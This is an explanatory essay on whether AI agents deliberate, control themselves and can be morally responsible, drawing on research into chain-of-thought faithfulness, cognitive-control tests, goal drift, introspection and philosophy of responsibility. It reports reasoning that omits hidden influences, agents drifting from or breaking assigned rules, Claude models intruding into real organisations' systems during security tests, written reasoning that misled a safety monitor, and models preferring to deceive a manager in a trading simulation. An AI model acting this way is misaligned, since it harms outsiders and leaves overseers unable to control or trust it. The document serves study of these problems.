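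If a system really does decide before it writes its reasons, it did not deliberate in writing. It may still have compared its options internally, since networks that play Sokoban and chess can look ahead without writing anything. Or it may have simply reacted to a cue, as happens with a habit. Researchers cannot tell from the text which of these happened, so they would have to look for the comparison inside the network.

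### Text that leaves something out

Written reasoning can guide a decision and still omit something that influenced it. Researchers usually test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a version in which the researcher first asks the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers A. The researcher asks again, but begins with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change. If its reasoning then supports C without mentioning the professor, the researcher counts the reasoning as unfaithful. If the model still answers A, the researcher leaves the case out.

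Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 open models, and their rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the text. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

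The result also depends on which text they check. In a simple keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A user who asks such a model for its reasons may get a much less complete account than the one it wrote while working.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time.

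Zaman and Srivastava object that a short account of a complicated computation has to leave things out, so a missing hint may mean only that the account is incomplete. They took cases in which small models had not mentioned the hint and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had mattered even though it omitted the hint. They also gave the models repeated attempts, and in 16 attempts Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's formatting, which suggests that some influences are much harder for a model to report than others.

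In a further analysis, reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried part of the hint's influence to the answer. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look for arguments for C, which then sway its decision. Such a model may well be weighing reasons, but the unmentioned hint has affected which ones it considers. The calm transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated under a "desperate" vector may be another example. An omission is therefore evidence that the text doesn't fully explain a choice, but only weak evidence that the system did not deliberate at all.

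### Do stated reasons predict the next choice?

If a stated reason guided a decision, it should help us predict what the system will do when the circumstances change slightly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the most capable at the start of the year. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its verdict. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is:

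$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{with} - Acc_{without}}{1 - Acc_{without}}$$

*Acc* is the share of predictions that are correct, measured with and without the explanation. If it rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.1/0.3, so the explanation has removed a third of the errors. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user.

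A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The model's own explanations seem to contain something an outsider would miss, unlike those of the students who read about the messy crib, who were no better than outsiders at explaining their own reactions. This doesn't prove that the stated reasons caused the choices, because a model could describe its own tendencies correctly without the description affecting them.

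Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

Each model answered each version only once, so some of these results could be due to chance, and one dilemma cannot settle whether a model responds to moral reasons. But the principle supports going straight on in both versions, so it probably didn't determine the model's choice in the first. An experimenter could test this by running both versions many times with the principle written into the reasoning, and again with it deleted. If the model spared the women just as often without the principle, that would suggest the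 principle justified its first choice but wasn't the reason for it.

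## Can the system restrain itself and revise its plans?

An agent can weigh its options well and still fail to act on its conclusion. Rational control has at least four parts, and a failure in any of them could have ended the documentation job at page 11.

| Part of rational control | How researchers test it | How it might have failed at page 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a strong response | Set a well-practised answer against the correct one | Training had made wrapping up the stronger response |
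| Switching rules | Change the rule without warning | The agent kept to a routine that suited shorter jobs |
| Holding a goal over time | Add competing goals to a long task | Polishing one section took the place of completing the document |
| Noticing one's own errors | Compare the system's confidence with its accuracy | The agent miscounted the pages and never doubted the count |

### Naming the ink

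In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in mismatched ink, such as "red" in green, and must name the ink colour. Adults read so automatically that the word interferes. They answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when word and ink match, and psychologists widely use such tasks to assess cognitive control (*How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, 2025). Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, define cognitive control as flexibly coordinating thought and action in pursuit of internal goals, which is close to rational control.

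PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes a study in which Patel and colleagues showed language models lists of such words. On mismatched lists, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colors correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. People stay accurate on long lists. Both models date from 2024. According to TechRadar, the researchers also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample in September 2025 and found only slight improvements.

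A model that loses its place in a list of 40 words will score badly even if it ignores their meaning well. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by presenting one item at a time as text, with a colour label in place of ink. The 54 open models it tested got 93% right when word and label agreed but 56% when they conflicted, compared with 98% and 93% for people. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time. These answers made up more than four fifths of their errors on those items, so the word was interfering. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better, and the conflict did not reliably lower their accuracy more than it lowers people's.

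*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports a similar weakness on a test where the model must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. Models were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response, but got about 40–60% right when they didn't.

### Changing the rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how readily people give up a rule that has stopped working. Each card shows one to four shapes in a single colour. The player matches it to one of four reference cards by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex often keep using the old rule, an error psychologists call perseveration.

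Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version of the test to three language models and 30 people. The people completed an average of 4.7 runs of ten. When the models read the cards as text and reasoned step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.0, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.8 and GPT-4o 4.6. When they had to answer immediately, none averaged more than 0.5. The models' success evidently depended mostly on written reasoning, as it did on the algebra problems of Lanham and colleagues.

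### What a human test measures in a machine

These models have probably read about both tests. To check whether that explained the scores, Hao and colleagues disguised the cards as alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results hardly changed. But the disguise kept the structure of the test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban from its structure alone. A model that recognised the card test would still have to infer each rule from feedback, because the rules came in random order. It would know that the rule was going to change, though, and people taking the test usually aren't warned of that.

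When researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten mismatched words with no instructions, it recognised the Stroop test but still got three wrong. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave familiar words new meanings in the prompt, creating conflicts that are unlikely to appear in any textbook. In four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the familiar meaning still interfered in 71% to 95% of cases. The interference therefore doesn't seem to come from descriptions of the test in the training data.

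A test that is hard for people can also lose its difficulty when it is adapted for a model. In the go/no-go test, people press a key for one colour and hold back for another, and they wrongly press about 21% of the time. None of the nine largest models that Hou and colleagues tested made this mistake. But people take the test against the clock, while the text version had no time limit and no key, so the models may have had no impulse to hold back. Hou and colleagues also grouped their 13 tests by the ability each is meant to measure in people. These groups did not predict the models' scores reliably better than random groups of the same size. A good score on one test of control is therefore weak evidence about control elsewhere, and researchers need to test control in the kind of work the system actually does.

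Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted card sorting for AI agents. Agents handled 90 scheduling requests with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked reliably at a time. The reliable group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65, and the agent could find out only from failed calls. To score how well an agent followed the changes, Ye measured the share of its calls that went to the reliable group after each change, then multiplied those shares together. An agent that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.25. In some runs, Ye advised the agent to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure.

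| Model | Tasks completed, no change of group | Tasks completed after a change to a group that had never worked before | Switching score | Switching score with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed most tasks despite its low switching score because it called the reliable tools alongside the failing ones. That is a sensible hedge if extra calls have no penalty, so the low score is weak evidence of poor control. The advice raised its score sixfold, so it could switch but did not do so by default. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often committed early to one group and stayed with it, like the bold robots in Tileworld, but it also improved with advice. The other two models barely improved, even though the advice explicitly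 stated the right policy.

### Keeping to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to minimise carbon emissions or to maximise profit. Emails and news stories then pushed it towards the other goal, without ever ordering it to change. The score is:

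$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here *φ_b* is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when it is not under pressure, and *φ_e* is the share under pressure. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

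That instruction was not enough in a harder version, where the agents had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then return to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still invested its new money correctly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents failed more often by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

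Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the transcript caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of equal length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. The agents seem to have continued the pattern of their earlier behaviour, even when it was nonsense. This evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

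*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports the explanation. Newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But several kept drifting when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment. After a long temporary phase, most of the others identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares. Identifying the correct goal was evidently not enough to make them reverse actions already in the record. For GPT-5-mini, part of the problem was an ambiguous prompt, and it recovered reliably once the instructions said that the budget included shares it already held.

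Drift can also occur without outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In a team of agents, for instance, the one that checks answers may reject so many over slight doubts that the team makes little progress.

### Drift or disagreement?

An agent can depart from an instruction without losing control. In another simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to treat insured patients first, then pressed them to treat the sickest first. An agent that switched would score badly, even if it switched because it judged the instruction to be wrong.

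In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found that agents often drift from their instructions towards values the model already has. Their agents completed 12 programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. A second model that read the transcripts judged these violations deliberate. With the values reversed, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept to the rule. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern on one pair of values, abandoning a rule that protected users' privacy.

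If GPT-5 mini had a settled objection to the rule, we would expect it to object from the first task. Its gradual change looks more like giving in to repeated pressure, but the comments also kept adding new arguments, which might have persuaded it. An experimenter could test this by showing one group of agents the same comment 12 times and another group 12 different arguments. If the repeated comment produced the same rise as the different arguments, the agents would be yielding to pressure rather than being persuaded.

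### Noticing one's own errors

To correct a mistake without help, a system needs some sign that it has made one. Hou and colleagues asked models to answer two-choice questions and rate their confidence. On average, a model rated its confidence higher for a right answer than for one of its wrong answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half. People scored 71%, and uninformative ratings would score 50%.

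The models' output probabilities were more informative. In the 41 models where the researchers could make a good comparison, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones 76% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors, but the models' stated confidence and bets reflected little of it. Of the 54 models, 37 placed the same bet on every answer. One of these, Gemma 3 27B, always bet low even though it was right 87% of the time.

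*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first released in October 2025, tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. The researchers steered a model towards a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. But its description of the thought as "overly intense" may have been embellishment.

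Another experiment tested whether a model could strengthen or weaken its internal representation of a word when instructed to. The model was told to write an unrelated sentence while either thinking about the word or trying not to. The representation was stronger when the model was told to think about the word. It was still above its usual level when the model was told not to, much as people struggle not to think of a white bear when told not to.

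*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injections and almost never reported one that had not happened. Researchers have since found similar abilities in open models, but they disagree about what the results show. Lederman and Mahowald examined whether a steered model detects an anomaly only because steering makes the input text look unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish an injection from a matched change to the input, which would mean they have only a general sense that something is odd. Steering might also just make models more likely to answer "yes", although Godet found above-chance detection in a version without yes-or-no answers.

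General anomaly detection would still be useful for control, since an agent can stop and check without knowing where a fault lies. A more serious problem is that information about a fault may not reach the model's answers. In *Latent Introspection*, open models usually denied that anything had happened, even though their output probabilities reflected the injection. Training can narrow this gap. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections without false alarms. However, all these models were answering a direct question about their own state, whereas an agent in the middle of a long job has to check without being asked.

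### When evidence failed to change the action

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic initially attributed the incidents largely to this mistake, because the models kept writing that the systems they had reached were simulated. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

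The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received, one at a time, and they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated such information as real in only 1% of steps and as part of the simulation in 72%. In the other 27%, it didn't address whether the information was real. Anthropic asked the fresh copies this directly, which could explain why the original model overlooked some of the evidence, but not why it so often concluded the opposite.

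Anthropic then reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, and varied the evidence. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, and in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. If the evidence had governed the model's actions, it would not have needed certainty before it stopped risking harm to strangers.

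Reminders worked, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message restricting it to its assigned targets. That rate fell to 55% after one further turn of its own activity and to 40% after three. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course because it has already begun it. This resembles the drift that newer models inherited from GPT-4o mini, except that Mythos 5 had produced the record itself.

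Claude Opus 4.7 failed in a different way, recognising that it had reached a real company but assuming that the exercise gave it permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it engaged with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero. The model responded to being told that it lacked permission, but it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

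An unreleased research model kept working after its assigned target had shut down and the task had become impossible. Models often fail to recognise impossible tasks, but this one may also have lacked an acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic reran it with a command for abandoning the task and promised not to penalise it for giving up, it gave up within four turns in every run. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command did not work.

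The written reasoning in the Mythos 5 case also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the claims about a simulation and about 50% when it could not. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in these tests, which makes it hard to know how often they would ignore evidence that their surroundings were real.

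## What control does moral responsibility require, and do machines have it?

Anthropic could work out what had gone wrong in Claude Mythos 5 without deciding whether the model deserved blame. People deserve blame only for what they controlled, but philosophers disagree about what kind of control blame requires. Their accounts are easiest to compare when applied to a single case.

Suppose a language agent keeps a water company's safety records. A manager orders it to delete twelve high lead readings from a school's taps before an inspector arrives. The agent refuses, replying that children may be drinking the water. We would praise an employee who did this, but whether the agent deserves any praise depends on what produced its refusal.

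### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him, and feels defeated when it does. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires moves him. All three take the drug, and none could have resisted it. Yet Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own.

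On Frankfurt's account, animals and very young children are wantons, but a wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants. A machine could therefore pass every test of planning and still be a wanton.

The records agent presumably has a tendency to follow orders and a tendency to avoid harm. If it refused only because the second tendency was stronger, it was a wanton. To be more than a wanton, it would need a further state that favours one of these tendencies as its motive. An experimenter could offer the agent standing instructions that would make it more obedient and see whether it declined them. But an agent that simply wants to prevent harm would also have a reason to decline, since becoming more obedient would lead to more harm later.

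A better test would keep the agent's conduct the same and vary only its motive. One set of instructions would have the agent refuse such orders because children could get hurt, and the other because the company could get fined. An agent that cares about its own motives, unlike a wanton, has a reason to prefer one set to the other. But a language model might say it prefers the nobler motive just because people usually do, so researchers would have to look for effects of that preference beyond the model's answers.

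### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look at the mechanism that produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and consider what that same mechanism would do in different circumstances. A responsible agent's mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. It must also be able to react to reasons, but only by being capable of acting differently in at least one situation that gives it sufficient reason to. Fischer and Ravizza set this second standard much lower because we blame weak-willed people, who often see a good reason and ignore it.

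The pattern matters because an agent could recognise a single reason by luck. If it counted danger to three children as a reason to keep the readings, but not danger to three hundred, it would not have understood the reason.

Now suppose the twelve readings came from a lead solution that the laboratory uses to calibrate its instruments, and a technician filed them under the school by mistake. Deleting them would correct the record, so a mechanism that recognises reasons should now carry out the order. One that reacts to the words "delete" and "inspector" would refuse again. If the wrapper around the model contains a filter that blocks all deletions before an inspection, the agent would also refuse in both cases, however the model assessed the order.

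Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which excludes people whose motives somebody has secretly implanted. On their account, we make a mechanism our own by taking responsibility for it. That means seeing that our choices affect the world, accepting that others may fairly praise or blame us for them, and basing this view of ourselves on evidence. A language agent's statement that it takes responsibility is weak evidence that it has such a view of itself, because models report their own internal states unreliably.

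### Having a choice

Fischer and Ravizza think a person can be responsible without having been able to act otherwise. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes that ability a condition of free will. On his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action to choose from, and has causal control over what it does.

List argues that a computer program can have alternatives even though its exact state at one moment fixes its next step, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Only one continuation is possible if we specify every number in the computer's memory, but several are possible if we specify only what the agent believes and wants, which is the level at which we explain choices. The same holds for people, whose brains might also turn out to be deterministic.

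An agent does not have to be unpredictable either. List's friends can predict that he won't order alcohol, because he dislikes it, but he still chooses his drink. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Church, he allegedly said that he could "do no other". Daniel Dennett took this as an example of a free act without alternatives. List thinks that Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. An agent that refused the manager's order every time could be free in the same way.

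Causal control requires that an agent's beliefs and goals make the difference to its actions. List breaks this into two conditions. For the records agent, they are that it would not have refused without the belief that deleting the readings would endanger children, and that it would also refuse in similar circumstances if it had that belief. Researchers can test both conditions by adding or removing the belief. Claude Mythos 5 did badly on a test much like this, since evidence that its target was real changed what it wrote but not how often it went ahead with its plan.

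List does not attribute free will where a simpler explanation works just as well. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move it thinks best, but also as a device that follows a fixed function from each position to the next. If the rule "refuse all deletions before an inspection" predicted everything the records agent did, we would not need to talk about choice.

Whether a simpler explanation is available seems to depend on how much researchers know, so a system could apparently lose its free will when somebody worked out its mechanism. List can avoid this problem by treating a successful explanation as evidence of free will rather than as part of its definition. List considers free will necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral cognition, which other animals arguably lack.

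### Moral agents without mental states

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), takes a very different approach. It requires only that an agent interact with its surroundings, act without constant outside direction, and change its behaviour through experience, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025). An agent that meets these conditions is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. It does not need beliefs, desires or free will.

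If the records agent learns from experience, it qualifies, and it would have qualified even if it had deleted the readings. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate accountability from responsibility. When a machine causes harm, we can identify it as the source and modify, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it meant harm.

This makes "moral agent" a very broad category. Formosa and colleagues use three toasters to illustrate the differences within it. The first burns your hand. The second has a warning light, which its designers added to prevent burns. The third, which is imaginary, turns on its light because it has concluded that it owes people a warning. Only the third comes close to being a moral agent in the usual sense, and they would count it only if it could reason like this across a wide range of new situations.

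Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, also evaluates systems by their behaviour, using ten criteria that include sensitivity to context and openness to correction. But Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents, and places responsibility with designers, companies and regulators. This seems a better use of behavioural criteria, which can help a water company decide whether to trust an agent with its records but can't establish whether the agent deserves credit for refusing an order.

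### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

The main objection to calling the refusal a choice is that software draws each token of a model's text at random, according to the network's probabilities. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that such a draw makes the output unpredictable without making the system its author. A person who promises something regards the promise as their own commitment and can admit to breaking it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and that responsibility for them stays with the people who design, deploy and use them.

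Random sampling can produce a false answer even when the model gives the true answer a higher probability. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found this when testing two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with questions about factual records they had been given. For example, one question was whether an equipment log with seven warnings contained more than five. Where the sampling settings left a false answer possible, about one answer in five was false. But the settings excluded the false answer entirely in 357 of 480 cases for Gemma and 449 of 480 for Qwen.

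How much the draw matters depends on how strongly the network favours one answer. If the records agent would refuse in 99 runs out of 100, chance plays almost no part. If it would refuse in only 55, the result is close to a coin toss, and the agent fails List's condition that it would do the same in similar circumstances. A reader cannot tell from one transcript which of these is the case.

Keshet's deeper objection is that models follow statistical patterns and never recognise reasons as reasons, even when a model writes out several options and picks one. But a network that has learned from statistics may still compute the consequences of its actions, as the Sokoban network did. Keshet also describes training as predicting the next token of human text, with no sampling until the model is in use. This omits the later training on rewards, which uses answers the models have sampled, so what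 an output achieves affects the training.

Keshet also argues that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in the next, without regarding either view as binding. This is a claim about how coherent models are, which researchers can measure, but they cannot measure whether a model's states mean anything to the model itself. Keshet requires such meaning and denies that the right functional organisation is enough to establish it. If that is right, no experiment on a model's behaviour or internal workings could answer the objection, and we would have to judge it by the theory of meaning behind it.

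### Whose goals are they?

Even if the records agent did choose, its choice might have served somebody else's goals. Formosa and colleagues argue that a bacterium swims towards food for the sake of its own survival, whereas current AI systems pursue only the objectives people set for them. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. On this view, the refusal belonged to the agent's developers, who had trained it to refuse such orders.

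But the bacterium did not choose to value survival either. It got that goal from natural selection. So a system can't be said to lack goals of its own just because they came from outside. "Pre-programmed" also describes a language model poorly. Nobody wrote a rule about lead readings in schools, and the agent applied something general to a new case.

Formosa and colleagues' claim about revision is better supported. Models sometimes abandon a rule, as GPT-5 mini did after reading repeated comments opposing the rule, but that looked more like giving in to pressure than reconsidering a value. Formosa and colleagues leave open whether future systems could have a limited form of moral agency.

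Shkolnikov ran an experiment to look for the source of a goal. In a simulation based on an earlier study, a trading agent called Alpha has traded on an inside tip, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it received non-public information. The models' preference for answering "no" was stronger when Amy did not already know the truth than when she did. Averaged over different wordings of the question, the difference was 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen, so the models were responding to whether a lie could work.

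Next, Shkolnikov tested whether the models would come up with the deception themselves. One prompt gave Alpha the objective of preserving its gains and stated that it would lose them if it admitted the tip. Another added an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so a goal and a motive had much less effect than explicit instructions. Even where models favoured deception, the objective could have come from the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the designs tested shows that an objective originated in the model, and knows of no other experiment that does.

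People probably would not pass this test. If researchers could trace every influence of a person's genes, parents, schools and friends, they would probably find no objective that originated in the person alone. List makes a similar point about law. Judges do not require defendants to have controlled the whole process that formed their character, because if they did, nobody would be responsible for anything.

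An exploratory result from the same study raises more doubt about whether the models had a goal at all. Shkolnikov told Alpha to maximise its returns and varied whether concealment would save or lose money. With positively worded questions, the instruction raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when lying would save money and by 3 points when it would lose money. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. An employee who takes on an employer's goal can pursue it consistently, whereas these models shifted slightly towards deception even when it worked against the goal. However, further checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered what lying would cost or gain.

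### Upbringing and training

Human upbringing raises the same problem about where goals come from. Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) describes JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult, JoJo has people tortured on a whim. When he reflects on his desires, he fully endorses them, so he meets Frankfurt's conditions. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

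On Wolf's view, JoJo's problem is not that his values came from his father, since we all get our values from somewhere and most of us can still recognise and correct some of our mistakes. If the records agent can tell why deleting the readings would be wrong, and could notice if its own values were leading it to act wrongly, it could still be morally responsible even though a company trained those values into it.

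Training makes such correction harder than upbringing does. Children encounter views from teachers, friends and books that conflict with their parents' views. They can argue back and keep revising their values for decades. A developer selects the training material, repeats the training until the model responds as intended, and usually fixes the weights before release. If a model came to doubt one of its values during a conversation, the doubt would normally disappear when the conversation ended, unless the wrapper saved it. Fischer and Ravizza also think children come to see themselves as responsible partly because adults treat them that way. Developers adjust a model that misbehaves, which is not the same as holding it responsible.

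Experimenters could test whether an agent can revise its principles by giving it two that eventually conflict, such as protecting customers and never contradicting a manager. They would check whether it notices the conflict, resolves it for a stated reason, and applies that reason to later cases nobody has mentioned to it. If a wrapper stores the agent's conclusions, the test can run over weeks of work.

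### Changing one moral fact

Whether a system responds to moral reasons is easier to test than whether it owns its goals. The basic method is to change one morally relevant fact, keep everything else the same, and check both what the system judges to be right and what it does.

For the records agent, every version of the case would include a laboratory note stating the source of the twelve samples. In the original, the note says they came from the school's taps, and in the altered version, from the calibration bottle. The two notes should have the same length and tone. A third version changes an irrelevant detail, moving the inspection from Monday to Tuesday. To measure judgement, the experimenters describe the case to the model in a fresh conversation and ask whether deleting the readings would be wrong. To measure action, they give the agent a working copy of the record system, issue the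 order, and log whether it deletes anything. They repeat each version many times.

The following results are invented. The first number in each cell is the percentage of runs in which the model judged deletion wrong, and the second is the percentage in which the agent refused.

| Version | Agent that responds to the reason | Agent that reacts to the wording | Agent that judges well but acts badly |
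|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from taps, Monday | 96 / 94 | 96 / 94 | 96 / 20 |
| Samples from bottle, Monday | 6 / 8 | 92 / 94 | 6 / 4 |
| Samples from taps, Tuesday | 95 / 94 | 96 / 95 | 95 / 22 |

With only the original case, the experimenters could not have distinguished the agent that responds to the reason from the one that reacts to the wording. If they had asked only for judgements, they would have missed the agent that judges well but acts badly. They could also test for the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require by raising the lead level in steps and checking whether refusals become more common.

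In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence in language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, the roadmap centrally distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. Haas and colleagues recommend varying both relevant and irrelevant facts. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

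The roadmap identifies three obstacles, which Freire and colleagues also summarise. First, a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data instead of working through the problem. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, such as one about artificial insemination that creates very unusual family relationships. Second, moral questions depend on many interacting considerations, and small changes of format can affect a model's answers. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Third, moral views differ between cultures, so a model that departs from the expected answer is not necessarily incompetent.

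That last obstacle is less serious for tests that compare a model with itself. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions before anyone decides which moral views a system should have. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the moral features a model identifies stay the same when only irrelevant details change. This approach also avoids using one language model to grade another's moral competence, which would assume the grader was already competent.

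### What the tests have measured

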